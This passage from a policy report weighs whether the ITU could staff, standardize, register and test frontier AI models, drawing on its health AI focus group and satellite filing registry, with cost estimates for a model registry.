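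So the ITU can help to produce a working evaluation tool, and at a price far below that of most government technology projects. But this work differs considerably from testing frontier models. A diagnostic system has a narrow task, and testers can compare its answers with diagnoses that doctors have confirmed. Testers of a general-purpose model have no comparable set of correct answers, and they have to look for abilities that its developer may not have noticed. The health work also depended on outside experts and a donor, and the framework leaves the use of the software to national regulators. It is better evidence that the ITU could organize the development of tests than that its staff could carry them out.

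The sandbox is weaker evidence. Someone could presumably use its shared compute to test a small model with publicly available weights, but the March 2026 report doesn't state how much compute there is, and the sandbox is meant for outside users. GENIE.AI probably requires more relevant skill, since its coordinators have to understand how the parts of a generative AI system fit together. But they work on an open system whose parts they can inspect, whereas the developers of most frontier models keep the weights secret.

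The ITU therefore appears to have some capacity to evaluate AI models, but none to evaluate frontier models.

### Hiring people who could

The ITU would have to recruit evaluators in what its human resources plan calls a "highly competitive labour market". It cannot compete freely on pay because it uses the UN common system's salary scales. An employee's pay depends on grade and length of service, with an adjustment for the cost of living in Geneva.

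The average cost of CHF 182,000 per post includes pension contributions, health insurance and other benefits, so the average salary is well below that. A senior specialist would earn more than the average, and international staff can get help with school fees and travel home. UN salaries are also generally free of national income tax. Even so, companies that build frontier models pay experienced researchers far more, often with shares as well. National AI security institutes also have to work within public budgets, but a government can approve special pay rates for its own institute. The ITU would find this harder, because other agencies on the same pay scales might object or ask for the same treatment.

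At ordinary ITU staff costs, employing twenty evaluators would require about CHF 3.6 million a year, excluding compute, which is equal to a quarter of the Standardization Sector's budget. Matching AI companies' salaries would multiply the cost.

Some researchers would accept lower pay to work in public service, examine several companies' models, or live in Geneva. The ITU receives about 110 applications for each fixed-term post, but that average covers all kinds of jobs, from accounting to radio engineering, and doesn't show how many applicants could test a frontier model.

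Hiring is slow as well. In 2022 the staff rules required the ITU to advertise professional posts for two months if they were open to outside candidates. The Secretary-General proposed shortening this period (ITU, 2022). The Joint Inspection Unit's *Review of Staff Recruitment Policies and Practices* (2026), which covers 28 UN organizations, found slow recruitment and recurring bureaucratic delays. The ITU's human resources plan lists hiring time as an indicator but gives no current figure.

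An audit at the World Food Programme (WFP), which is also part of the UN system, found that hiring international professionals took 226 days on average, against a benchmark of 120. The WFP is much larger than the ITU and was cutting staff at the time, so the ITU may well be faster. At the WFP's pace, an evaluator whose post the ITU opened on 1 January would be hired in mid-August, and developers could have released new models by then.

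The ITU is trying to recruit staff faster. It expected to finish a new recruitment policy in 2026 and is moving to Inspira, a recruitment system it will share with other UN bodies. It also wants more flexible contracts for short projects and specialist work.

Contract length also matters. The ITU's *Vacancy Notice Nº 22P-2017/SG-HRMD/EXTERNAL/P5* (2017) offered a senior post in its personnel department for two years, with the possibility of two more. Similar terms might not deter AI evaluators, since AI researchers change employers often. The bigger problem is that evaluators could leave for a company whose models they had tested. The ITU would then lose their experience, and other companies might worry about the secrets the evaluators had learned from them.

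Consultants could start sooner, but members are asking the ITU to use fewer of them. A policy that the secretariat was drafting in May 2026 would let managers hire consultants only for short assignments with a defined output, and not for the functions of regular staff. A consultant could then design a particular test, but it would be hard to staff a permanent testing team with consultants. The Deputy Secretary-General told the ITU's Council that adding staff posts to do consultants' work would be "financially untenable".

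The ITU can also borrow staff. In February 2026 it had nine people on loan through partnerships with governments and other organizations, and five junior professionals under a separate partnership scheme. Loans avoid some of the difficulty over pay, but a government that lends an evaluator may expect something in return, especially if the evaluator is testing a model from a rival country.

Finally, the ITU must recruit on "as wide a geographical basis as possible" while seeking the highest competence. Its regular staff come from 114 countries. This mix helps with most of its work, and would also help an AI overseer gain trust. But experience of testing frontier models is concentrated in a few countries, mainly those with leading developers or a national testing institute. If the ITU hired purely for that experience, the team would probably be mostly American, British and Chinese, and many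 member states would object.

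## How volunteer study groups do the technical work

The ITU probably employs nobody to test frontier models, but its study groups draw on engineers from companies, ministries, universities and research institutes. These engineers have helped the ITU complete or begin more than 470 AI standards and related publications. If members could direct some of that effort towards frontier AI, the secretariat would need fewer specialists of its own.

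### From a proposal to a Recommendation

Suppose a mobile operator repairs network faults with an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision. The operator wants a standard way to report how often such agents make a fault worse. One of its engineers writes a proposal, which the ITU calls a contribution, and sends it to the study group for that field. The study group places the work under a Question, a topic of study with a written scope. An expert called a rapporteur leads the work on the Question, and an editor maintains the draft. Over a series of meetings, many of them online, other members send contributions, and the editor updates the draft with whatever the group agrees on.

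The rapporteur, the editor and the other experts usually work for ITU members, which pay their salaries and travel costs. A telecom operator, for example, pays the ITU a membership fee and also pays its own engineer to do the ITU's technical work. ITU staff organize the meetings, publish the documents and advise the chair on procedure, while the experts decide what the standard contains.

When the study group thinks the draft is mature, it gives its "consent", and approval begins. A working text of Recommendation A.8, the standard that governs the fast approval procedure, describes the stages (ITU, 2023). The January 2024 edition did not change the procedure itself (ITU, 2024).

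| Stage | Who does the work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal and drafting | Members' experts | No fixed limit, often a year or more |
| Consent | The study group or one of its working parties | One meeting |
| Last call | Staff publish the draft and members comment | 4 weeks |
| Resolving comments | Rapporteur, editor and other experts | Normally 2 weeks to compile the comments, then as long as it takes to settle them |
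| Additional review | Staff publish the new draft and members comment | 3 weeks |
| Approval at a meeting, if members still disagree | The study group | At least 3 weeks' notice |
| Publication online | Staff | Within 2 weeks of the meeting |

A draft can skip most of these stages. If nobody comments during the four-week last call except to correct spelling, the ITU considers the standard approved without a vote. If members still disagree after the additional review, the study group takes the draft up at a meeting and tries to reach a decision that nobody opposes. If it can't, the standard passes unless two or more of the governments present oppose it. A company can therefore delay a standard but needs support from governments to stop one. Associates, which pay the lowest company fee, may comment only during the last call, according to the ITU.

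The ITU approves standards much faster than it used to. Lightwave's *ITU-T accelerates standards process* reports that until 1988 the ITU approved them only at the end of each four-year study period. By the late 1990s approval took about nine months. The fast procedure that members adopted in 2000 cut the time between consent and approval to as little as 10 weeks.

Standards with "policy or regulatory implications" must still take the slower, traditional route. The study group decides at one meeting that the draft is ready, the Director of the standards bureau consults all member states, and the group can approve the draft at a later meeting if no government there objects. Companies can help write such a standard but have no say in the final decision. A reasonable guess is that this route takes nine months, since it resembles the ordinary procedure of the late 1990s. A draft on the fast route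 must switch to the slow one if a single government at the approval meeting declares that the text has regulatory implications.

### What the experts' time is worth

The ITU's budget for 2026 and 2027 gives the Standardization Sector CHF 28.0 million, including CHF 24.8 million for the Bureau and CHF 2.2 million for study group meetings. More than half of the meeting money is for staff, and about a third is for travel. The Bureau's share includes CHF 9.7 million for the department that supports the study groups. The budget has no line for the time experts spend writing the standards.

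The ITU does not publish a value for volunteers' time, but a rough calculation shows the scale. If 1,000 experts each spent four weeks a year on ITU standards, they would contribute 4,000 weeks, or about 77 years of work. At the ITU's average staff cost of CHF 182,000 a year, that would be worth about CHF 14 million, as much as the whole Sector spends in a year. Many of these experts probably earn more than ITU staff, so the real value per week is likely higher.

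The disadvantage is that the ITU cannot tell the experts what to work on. Companies send engineers to work on standards that affect their own products and networks, and the list of AI standards reflects this. The ITU says Study Group 21, the multimedia group, is responsible for more than 150 AI-related Recommendations. Its projects include a method of compressing images with machine learning and a standard for embodied AI (AI that controls robots or other machines). Study Group 12 works on using machine learning to predict the quality of phone calls, and Study Group 5 has a new standard for assessing the environmental impact of AI systems. The work closest to frontier AI is in Study Group 17, the security group, which is drafting standards on threats to AI agents and on verifying an agent's identity.

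### The focus group on AI for health

A study group can also set up a focus group, a temporary body that explores a subject before formal standards work begins. People from outside the ITU's membership may join. A focus group cannot approve a Recommendation, so it hands its reports to its parent study group, which may base a Recommendation on them.

The ITU came closest to evaluating AI models itself through the Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health, which built the medical benchmarking software. Study Group 16 and the World Health Organization (WHO) ran the focus group from July 2018 to September 2023. Doctors and regulators had no established way to judge the quality of medical AI, and the group set out to create one. Participation was free and open to all, according to the group's final report, ITU's *Shaping ethics, regulation and standardization in AI for health*. Seven working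 groups wrote general guidance, and 24 topic groups applied it to particular medical problems, such as malaria detection and dentistry.

#### Testing on hidden data

The group's central idea was to test AI systems on cases that their developers had never seen. For a system that diagnoses skin disease from photographs, a hospital would supply photographs with the correct diagnoses. The group could publish a few to show developers the format, and would keep the rest secret. A developer would then submit its finished model to an assessment platform, which would run the model on the secret photographs and calculate its scores. ITU (2023) specifies this sequence. Secrecy is important because a developer who has the test cases can train a model to do well on them, and the model may then fail on new patients.

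ITU's *Data requirements* (2023) required data donors to state where they stored the secret cases and who had seen them, and to declare any conflicts of interest. An independent specialist had to check the diagnoses. Donors also had to describe their collection methods in enough detail for other institutions to gather more data.

The same document describes a problem the group had not solved. Many of the organizations with good medical data also develop medical AI. Testing them on their own data would be unfair, because they know the answers. Excluding them from the tests would make them less willing to give data. The group could test each developer only on data from the others, but then every donor would have a reason to supply poor images or wrong diagnoses to lower its competitors' scores. The document left the solution to the leaders of each medical topic.

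#### The platform

According to the ITU, volunteers had been writing code for the platform since October 2020. The planned software would store and label medical data, train models on data that could not leave a hospital, run the tests and report the results. More than 40 developers, regulators and medical professionals from five continents took part.

The work took longer than the group had expected. According to the ITU, the group asked for two more years, until September 2022, to complete its main objectives. It then continued for another year. ITU's *Report of the 19th meeting (Meeting S) of the Focus Group* (2023) shows that by early July 2023, almost three months before the group closed, the team had tried out a prototype in several small projects and could run submitted models in isolated software containers. It had not yet worked out where and how to give those containers access to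 test data, and an example benchmark was still on its list of next steps. Participants discussed how to attract more contributors and who would maintain the platform.

#### What the group completed

The group finished 36 documents, including reports on 15 of its 24 medical topics and guidance on ethics, regulation and clinical evaluation. ITU's *Overview of the FG-AI4H deliverables* (2023) lists the documents the group approved and those it archived unfinished. The group archived its descriptions of the evaluation process and the assessment platform, which it had last updated in May 2020. It also archived the document on assessment methods. The approved specification for technical tests refers readers to that document for how to choose and define the scores, so archiving it left a gap in the specification.

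The final report describes the platform as a running proof of concept and the framework as a "solid starting point", but says the work was "far from complete". It also says that large language models became popular only as the group was about to close, so the group did not address them. These models power chatbots, which many people now ask about their health.

The ITU presents the proof of concept more favourably, and fairly, as a demonstration of the kinds of measurements that could help developers and regulators. The group achieved a lot for its budget. Its last full meeting drew 179 participants, while the ITU named only five of its own staff as the group's secretariat. But the volunteers were much better at writing guidance than at building a service. Regular testing requires people to maintain the software, keep the data secure and be available when a new model arrives, which is hard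 for volunteers with other jobs.

*Machine Learning for Health*, an article about auditing medical AI, recommends trial audits to check that procedures "developed on paper" work in practice. The same caution applies to any future ITU standard for testing frontier models, because a study group could approve a sensible procedure before anyone has shown that it works on a real model.

#### What became of it

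In July 2023 the ITU, WHO and the World Intellectual Property Organization launched a successor, the Global Initiative on AI for Health. According to the ITU, the initiative decided at its first meeting to revive some of the old groups. It also kept the open-source software project.

The successor has given up part of the original plan. At a meeting in Singapore in March 2025, its working group on evaluation agreed that it was "not positioned to certify or evaluate specific tools" and would instead write toolkits to help governments do their own evaluations (ITU, 2025). The working group on data preferred to leave datasets on their owners' servers and publish an index of them, unless a project needed central storage. This is cheaper and avoids some privacy problems, but the ITU would not normally hold the hidden test data that was central to the 2018 plan.

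The change is probably sensible in health care, where many countries already have regulators who can use a toolkit. Few countries have an equivalent body for frontier AI, so a toolkit for testing frontier models would have far fewer users.

### Benchmarks for telecoms and rules for agents

Two newer projects bring the ITU nearer to the technology in frontier models. In one, Study Group 13, which covers future networks, is developing a framework for benchmarking generative AI in telecoms. Like the health tests, a telecoms benchmark can have a narrow subject and answers that experts can check, such as the cause of a known network fault. It could help an operator choose between models. It would be much less useful for finding out whether a model could help someone attack the network, because a model can be good at diagnosing faults and bad at helping with attacks, or the reverse.

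The ITU announced a Focus Group on Agentic AI at the AI for Good summit in July 2026. The group is meant to develop frameworks for trusted digital identity and to keep the behaviour of AI agents "trustworthy and accountable" throughout their lifecycle, according to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). Digital identity suits the ITU, which has long worked on how devices and networks identify each other. If an agent books a flight or moves money, the airline or bank needs to know whose agent it is.

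Accountable behaviour is harder to test than identity. An agent that proves its identity can still delete the wrong files. To find out how often that happens, testers have to give it realistic tasks and watch what it does. The focus group can recommend how to do this, but the health group found that setting up a service to run a test is much harder than recommending one.

### Could study groups keep up with frontier AI?

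Frontier developers often release new models months apart. If a standard takes a year to draft and nine months to approve, several generations of models may appear before it is ready. The fast procedure would save at most about six months, and it may not be available. A standard for registering or testing frontier models would almost certainly have regulatory implications, and a single government that disliked it could insist on the slow procedure.

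Revising standards is slow too. Recommendation A.8 advises members to usually wait at least two years before changing an approved text, unless the change corrects a significant error or adds to the text without altering what members agreed. This stability is useful for network equipment that operators keep for a decade, but a list of dangerous abilities to test for could be out of date within months.

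Members could avoid much of this problem by standardizing only what changes slowly. A Recommendation might set the format of a registry entry, the conditions for a fair test and the contents of a test report, and leave the test tasks to a separate list that experts could update every month. But writing and trying out those tasks would be continuous work, which is poorly suited to a committee of volunteers.

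Study groups also might not attract the right experts. The health group is an encouraging precedent because regulators volunteered for it. Officials from the German, Chinese and Indian drug and device regulators were vice-chairs of its working group on regulation, and someone from the European Medicines Agency attended as an observer. National AI security institutes could take part in study groups in the same way, as members of their governments' delegations and without paying a fee. Their main constraint would be time, since experienced evaluators are scarce and drafting would take them away from testing.

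Frontier developers can easily afford a Sector Member's fee, but they may see little benefit in attending because they can already set technical conventions without the ITU. At the Singapore meeting, for example, the health initiative's data group planned to check whether its own protocol for exchanging data and models would be compatible with Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a method of connecting AI models to outside data and tools. In that case the standards body was adapting to a developer's specification. Developers would have a much stronger reason to attend if a major government intended to make an ITU standard on frontier models compulsory.

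Experts from poorer countries may want to attend meetings but have nobody to pay for it. Participants in Singapore raised the need to include more than "self-funded experts", and WHO was looking for money to widen participation. Without such support, the countries and companies that can spare staff will have the most influence on the text.

### Secrets and self-interest

During approval of a study group's draft, the Bureau makes the text and members' comments available to all member states and Sector Members, so a small country or a rival company can catch a mistake. This openness makes study groups a bad place to develop sensitive tests. A test of whether a model gives real help with making a biological weapon may contain dangerous information. Even a harmless test loses much of its value if developers can read the questions beforehand.

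A Recommendation could still describe how to protect a secret test, including who may see it and how often to replace the questions. An organization with vetted staff and secure computers would then have to keep the test, which neither a study group nor a focus group that anyone can join could do.

The most common worry about industry standards is that companies influence the rules for their own products, and the health group is a documented case. According to *Online Symptom Checkers*, an article on evaluating programs that suggest a diagnosis from a patient's symptoms, the companies Ada, Healthily, Babylon and Buoy Health all took part in the topic group on testing such programs. Employees of Ada and Healthily also edited the group's report. Editors on other topics also came from companies, with one from Tencent Healthcare for AI in endoscopy and one from Infervision, a medical imaging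 company, for chest scans.

The companies can reply that they understand the products best. *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors*, a study of a symptom checker, mentions its authors' "active participation" in the focus group and their hope of contributing to an open and transparent framework. Openness provides some protection, because competitors and governments can see who proposed what and object. As a formal safeguard, participants in any ITU standard should also disclose, from the outset, patents that might be needed to follow it. The health group put people from outside industry in charge of some general guidance. For example, a UK health official co-chaired the working group on clinical evaluation, although one of her two co-chairs worked for Ada.

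These safeguards are probably good enough for writing guidance, but less so for setting the tests. *Online Symptom Checkers* cites advice from the Care Quality Commission, England's health care regulator, to build a national set of real patient histories "not shared with suppliers". Companies could then comment on the method but not see the questions.

The conflict of interest would be worse for frontier AI. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so fewer competitors would notice if one left something out to suit itself. A developer could argue for testing models only before public release, which would exempt models it uses only internally. It might have honest practical reasons, and delegates from telecom companies would have trouble judging them. Experts from AI security institutes would be better able to challenge such a proposal, so their attendance matters more than that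 of another dozen companies.

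## Running a registry of models

The ITU has kept registers of radio use for decades. Its Master International Frequency Register records which frequencies governments have assigned to which radio stations, including satellites. Keeping the satellite entries accurate is the secretariat's closest equivalent to registering frontier AI models. The ITU publishes enough about the cost and delays of this work to show what a model registry might need.

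### How a satellite becomes an entry

If a company plans to launch 500 internet satellites, its government must file the orbits, frequencies and signal strengths with the ITU, because companies cannot file directly. Governments file through an online system, which 157 of them had registered to use by February 2026, according to ITU's *Report to the Thirty-Third Meeting of the Radiocommunication Advisory Group* (2026).

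Staff in the radio Bureau's Space Services Department first check that the filing is complete enough to process. Engineers then examine whether it complies with the Radio Regulations, the treaty on the use of radio, and identify which existing or planned networks it could disturb. The Bureau publishes the result so that other governments can comment, and those whose networks are at risk negotiate with the filing government, a step called coordination. The filing government then notifies the ITU of the frequencies the satellites will actually use. Staff examine these too and enter them in the register if they comply. The company must start using the frequencies within seven years of the original submission.

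Most of this happens on time. The exception is the request for coordination, which the Bureau has to publish within four months. In ITU's *Cost Recovery for the Processing of Satellite Network Filings* (2026), Secretary-General Bogdan-Martin reported that publication was taking 14 months, down from a peak of 17 in June 2025.

### Staff, software and the backlog

Handling satellite network filings takes the equivalent of 62.6 full-time staff, according to ITU's *Satellite Network Filings* (2026). About 46 of them are professionals below director level, mostly in the two middle grades, and 15 are support staff. Each full-time position costs an average of CHF 188,000 a year.

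The Bureau Director, Mario Maniewicz, told the Council that he had enough staff when each filing covered one geostationary satellite, which stays above the same point on the equator. Companies now file for constellations of thousands in lower orbits. The Bureau received filings for about 200,000 satellites in December 2025 alone, and another operator then announced it would file for a million. Many of these satellites may never be launched, but the staff have to process every filing.

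Old software makes this harder. Parts of it are written in Fortran and Visual Basic 6, programming languages that few developers still use, and it runs on outdated servers in the ITU's building. The Bureau is testing AI tools to translate the old code. Maniewicz estimated that modernization would cost about CHF 3 million. The ITU reports that he also wanted three more engineers to clear the backlog and warned that training them could take up to a year. The Council agreed to strengthen the department for two years.

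Similar delays have shortened before. Satellite Today (2001) reported that the wait for registration, which it had called a "scandal" in April 2000 when it was 142 weeks, had fallen to 96 weeks by that September. In August 2017 coordination requests were taking almost eight months, and by October ITU staff had cut this to 4.8 months. So the secretariat can recover from a surge in filings, but a model registry with a 14-month delay would be of little use.

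### Why the fees fall short

Under a Plenipotentiary Conference resolution, the ITU is supposed to recover the cost of satellite filings from those who file. The draft budget for 2026–2027 put the full cost at CHF 22.8 million a year. Fees brought in CHF 16.2 million in 2024 and 2025 combined, against CHF 28 million budgeted, and covered about 35 per cent of the cost for those two years. Members' ordinary contributions paid for the rest.

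The ITU invoiced only CHF 17.7 million over the two years, mainly because the mix of filings changed. Governments filed fewer geostationary networks, which generally carry higher fees, and more constellations than the budget assumed. Each member state also gets one free filing a year and can choose its most expensive one. The 53 free filings in 2025 would otherwise have brought in more than CHF 1.8 million. Unpaid bills did not cause the shortfall, since filers paid more than 99 per cent of the invoices on time.

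The backlog also delays income, because under the accounting rules a fee counts as income only once the Bureau has published the filing. At the end of 2025, the ITU had invoiced CHF 4.2 million for filings it had yet to publish, and it had not yet invoiced about 190 other requests, worth an estimated CHF 3.8 million. Clearing the backlog would bring in this money only once, and fees would still fall short of the full cost, since even the CHF 28 million in the budget was only about three-fifths of it.

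The size of the gap between fees and costs depends on how the ITU counts overhead. ITU's *Proposed Methodology for Calculation of SNF Cost Recovery* (2025) divides the CHF 22.8 million into CHF 11 million in direct costs and CHF 11.8 million for support services, an overhead of 107 per cent. The secretariat called this excessive. ITU's *Satellite Network Filing (SNF) Cost Methodology* (2026) proposes allocating support costs mainly by headcount and floor space, which would reduce overhead to 23.7 per cent of direct costs and the yearly total to CHF 15.8 million. By this measure, fees in 2024 and 2025 covered about half the cost.

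In January 2026 fees rose for large constellations, which no longer qualify for a free filing, and all fees went up by about 10 per cent for two years. Members have not agreed on what should follow. The United States (2026) opposed the new costing method, three countries including Russia wanted the regular budget to pay for overhead, and several councillors defended the free filings. The secretariat hopes to introduce new fees in 2028 and expects income of only CHF 20 million over 2028 and 2029.

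An AI registry could avoid some of these problems. For example, if developers paid an annual fee, the registry's income would not depend on how quickly staff processed entries. Giving developers a reason to pay would be harder. An entry in the ITU's register gives a satellite operator's frequencies international recognition and protection from later arrivals. An AI developer would get only scrutiny for its fee, unless governments made registration a condition of selling the model.

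### What a model registry would hold

To be useful to governments, a registry of frontier models would need at least five kinds of information.

| Entry | What the developer declares | What staff could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Legal name, owners, responsible contact | Company registers, confirmation from the home government |
| Training compute | Total calculations, number and type of chips, length of training | Their own arithmetic, filings with other regulators |
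| Place of training | Data centres and who runs them | Declarations by cloud companies, the sites' known power supply |
| Safety documents | Test results, safeguards, plans for dangerous abilities | The version of the model actually released, and the developer's earlier promises |
| Incidents | What went wrong, when, and what the developer did about it | Press reports, complaints, notices to national authorities |

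In the simplest design, staff only check that every field is filled in. To check whether the answers are consistent with each other, the secretariat needs staff who know how companies train models.

Training compute shows how such a check works. Developers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. For most language models, a good approximation is:

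**Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used for each token × tokens of training text**

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the word fragments it reads. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, says the model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula therefore gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The report also lists 2.788 million hours of chip time, or about 10 billion seconds, so each chip would have averaged 3.3 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second. That is roughly a third of its rated speed, which is normal for large training runs, so the figures are consistent.

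Consistent figures can still be false or incomplete. A developer could understate tokens and chip time by the same proportion. DeepSeek said its chip hours left out earlier research and trial runs, so a registry would have to define what developers must count.

### Registration duties already in force

Several governments already require developers to notify them about advanced models or publish information about the models. These rules differ in when they apply and what developers must disclose.

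| Law | Which models it covers | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ FLOP, and the European Commission can designate other models | Notify the Commission within two weeks, document the model, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ FLOP, with extra duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days |
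| South Korea's AI Basic Act | From 10²⁶ FLOP, with further conditions | Assess and manage risks, and submit the results to the science ministry |
| China's rules on generative AI | Public services that could influence opinion, whatever their compute | Pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator |

The EU has the closest thing to a registry of frontier models. A developer must notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the threshold for presumed systemic risk, which can be before training ends. The developer may argue that the model nonetheless doesn't pose such a risk. The Commission must publish a list of the models that pose systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. In the United States, a 2023 executive order from President Biden required developers to report models above 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

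The number of models a registry would cover depends heavily on the threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had identified more than 30 trained with over 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast between 103 and 306 models above that threshold by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶. China's much broader rules had produced 346 registered services by March 2025.

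A fixed threshold also stops singling out frontier models over time. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, one of the most capable models of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and many ordinary models now exceed that. Kumar and Manning tried a moving threshold, which counts only models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. A moving threshold seems better for an international registry with a small staff, although developers would find it harder to know in advance whether they had to register.

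The ITU could save developers work by accepting the same form they file with national authorities. California and the EU, for example, ask for overlapping information about safety. An international registry would add the most in countries that don't require developers to file, but their governments may be the least willing to support one.

### What two designs would cost

The ITU's figures for satellite staff can be used to estimate the cost of two possible model registries, one that only stores declarations and one that also checks them for consistency. Both estimates assume 60 new models and 300 updates a year. These numbers are high for a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and 60 models is about four times as many as the moving threshold would cover.

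The registry that stores declarations would need four people: a head, a records officer, a software and security specialist, and an assistant. If a new entry takes a day and an update half a day, this work would take 210 days a year, or about one person's time. The other three would keep the system running and chase late filings. A secure filing system would add CHF 200,000 a year, assuming it costs CHF 1 million to build and lasts five years.

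The registry that checks declarations would need twelve people. Five would be analysts: three with experience of training large models, one specialist in chips and data centres, and one who reads safety documents and incident reports. The analysts would have 1,000 working days a year, at 200 each. Spending ten days on each new model and one on each update would take 900 of these and leave 100 for incidents. The other seven staff would be a head, a security engineer, a software developer, a legal officer, a liaison officer for governments and two assistants. The estimate also includes CHF 800,000 a year for stronger security and for commercial data on chips and data centres.

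| Yearly cost | Storing declarations | Checking declarations |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | CHF 0.73 million | CHF 2.38 million |
| Systems and data | CHF 0.20 million | CHF 0.80 million |
| Overhead at 23.7% | CHF 0.22 million | CHF 0.75 million |
| **Total** | **CHF 1.15 million** | **CHF 3.94 million** |

The salaries are based on the ITU's cost per grade, such as CHF 214,000 for a senior engineer and CHF 181,000 for the grade below. They are probably too low for people who have trained large models. If the five analysts cost twice as much, a registry that checks declarations would cost about CHF 5.3 million. If overhead returned to 107 per cent, storing declarations would cost CHF 1.9 million and checking them CHF 6.6 million, even with analysts on ordinary pay.

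A registry that checks declarations would cost three to four times as much as one that only stores them, but only a quarter of what the ITU spends on satellite filings by its new method. Member states could pay for it by raising their contributions by about 3.5 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a registry that only stores declarations.

In principle, fees could also cover the cost. With 60 new models a year, a developer would pay CHF 19,000 per model for storage or CHF 66,000 for checking. For comparison, the secretariat values an average coordination request for a satellite network at CHF 20,000. Any company that can afford to train a frontier model can afford either amount. But with 15 models a year, the fee for checking would have to rise to CHF 262,000 unless the registry cut its staff. Most of the income would also come from a few companies, so the registry would depend on individual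 developers far more than the ITU now depends on any one company. Ordinary contributions, or a fee that governments pay on behalf of their developers, would be a safer source of income.

### What the radio staff could contribute

The Radiocommunication Bureau has much of the administrative skill that a model registry needs. Its staff know how to turn treaty rules into forms, reject incomplete filings, keep records that rival governments accept and run a filing system around the clock. They already handle technical disputes between parties that distrust each other. They could probably set up the storage design within a year or two, given the money and a mandate.

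Checking entries in a model registry would require different expertise from checking satellite filings. Satellite engineers calculate interference from well-understood physics, whereas estimates of training compute depend on assumptions about methods that developers often keep secret. Nothing in the Bureau's published work suggests that it employs people who have trained large models. The Bureau publishes satellite filings so that other governments can object, but a model registry would need a confidential section, since the location of a training site or the details of a failed safeguard could help thieves and attackers.

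The Bureau has also had little practice with urgent reports about AI. Four months is a reasonable deadline for examining a satellite filing when the launch is several years away, but staff would have to read a developer's report of a stolen model the same day.

The Bureau is, however, building a tool that resembles a consistency check. Argus, an online system for large constellations, will use public data to compare satellites' actual orbits with the orbits governments have declared, and show whether each satellite is staying within the permitted limits of altitude and inclination. In February 2026 Argus was still running on fictitious data, with real systems due to follow during the year. No public source of data on AI models is as reliable as satellite tracking.

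### Who would notice a false entry?

Much of the radio register's accuracy comes from people outside the ITU. If a station uses a frequency it shouldn't, it disrupts broadcasts in a neighbouring country, whose government can often trace the signal with its own monitoring stations. At its March 2026 meeting, the Radio Regulations Board, which rules on disputes about the treaty, heard complaints from Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania about interference with satellite navigation, and from Italy's neighbours about Italian FM stations (ITU, *Minutes of the 101st meeting of the Radio Regulations Board*, 2026).

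Exposing a violation doesn't always end it. After Maniewicz wrote to the Italian foreign ministry asking for the interference to stop, most of the affected countries still reported little progress. But the ITU at least knew about the interference without having to look for it.

A false entry about an AI model causes no such disturbance, since competitors' models work as well as before even if a developer declares only half the compute it used. Satellite operators gain by filing for more than they will use, because a filing reserves frequencies, and the seven-year deadline exists partly to clear out such claims. An AI developer would instead benefit from declaring too little, because a lower figure may spare it safety duties. The ITU's long experience with exaggerated filings would therefore be of limited help.

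Once a model is on the market, its performance can suggest whether its developer declared the compute accurately. If a model does far better than others with the same declared compute, the secretariat would have reason to ask why. The developer may have found a more efficient method, as developers keep doing. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. Performance could perhaps reveal that a developer had declared a tenth of the true figure, but probably not that it had declared half.

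Other companies' records are a more promising check on what developers report. Chip makers know how many chips they sold to whom, and cloud companies know how much computing time each customer bought. If these suppliers also had to file with the registry, staff could compare their figures with the developers', as tax authorities compare the wages that employers and workers report. A developer that builds its own chips and data centres would escape part of this check. Staff could also compare a developer's entries with what it told the EU or California, if those authorities were allowed to share it, and ask the developer to explain any discrepancies.

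Employees may be the best source, because they know what the company did. California's law protects certain staff who report serious dangers, and the ITU could offer a confidential reporting channel. But the ITU could not shield employees from dismissal or prosecution, so the channel's effectiveness would depend on the legal protections where they live.

The hardest case is a model that a developer trains and uses internally without registering it. Customers never see it and competitors cannot test it. To find it, registry staff would have to investigate what each large cluster of chips had been used for.

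## Testing frontier models

A registry can record how much compute a developer used to train a model, but governments can't tell from that figure whether the model could break into a hospital's network. Testers have to run the model to find out, and much of their work begins months before they receive it.

### One evaluation, step by step

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in two months, and a government institute wants to know whether the model would help criminals attack company networks.

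#### Agreeing on access

The institute and the developer first settle which version of the model the testers will get, for how long, and what they may publish. Testers need a version without safeguards, because a model's refusal to attack a network doesn't show whether it could. The US government's testing centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. The agreements cover tests before and after release, and Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that they allow developers to supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that the testing will take place in classified environments. The centre's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue on updated terms, according to Axios'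 *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

A first agreement can take months because lawyers have to settle questions such as who pays if a model leaks. After that, adding the next model may take only days.

#### Describing the threat

A threat model describes who might use the AI model to cause harm, what harm they might cause, and how. "Could help hackers" is too vague to test. The institute might instead describe a gang of three people with ordinary programming skills who have stolen a company employee's password and want to lock the company's backups. Testers can then check separately whether the model helps the gang explore the network, gain administrator rights and reach the backups.

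Two or three specialists could write this in a few weeks with almost no compute. For biological or chemical weapons they would also need a secure room, because a list of the steps that attackers find hardest is itself dangerous.

#### Building the tasks

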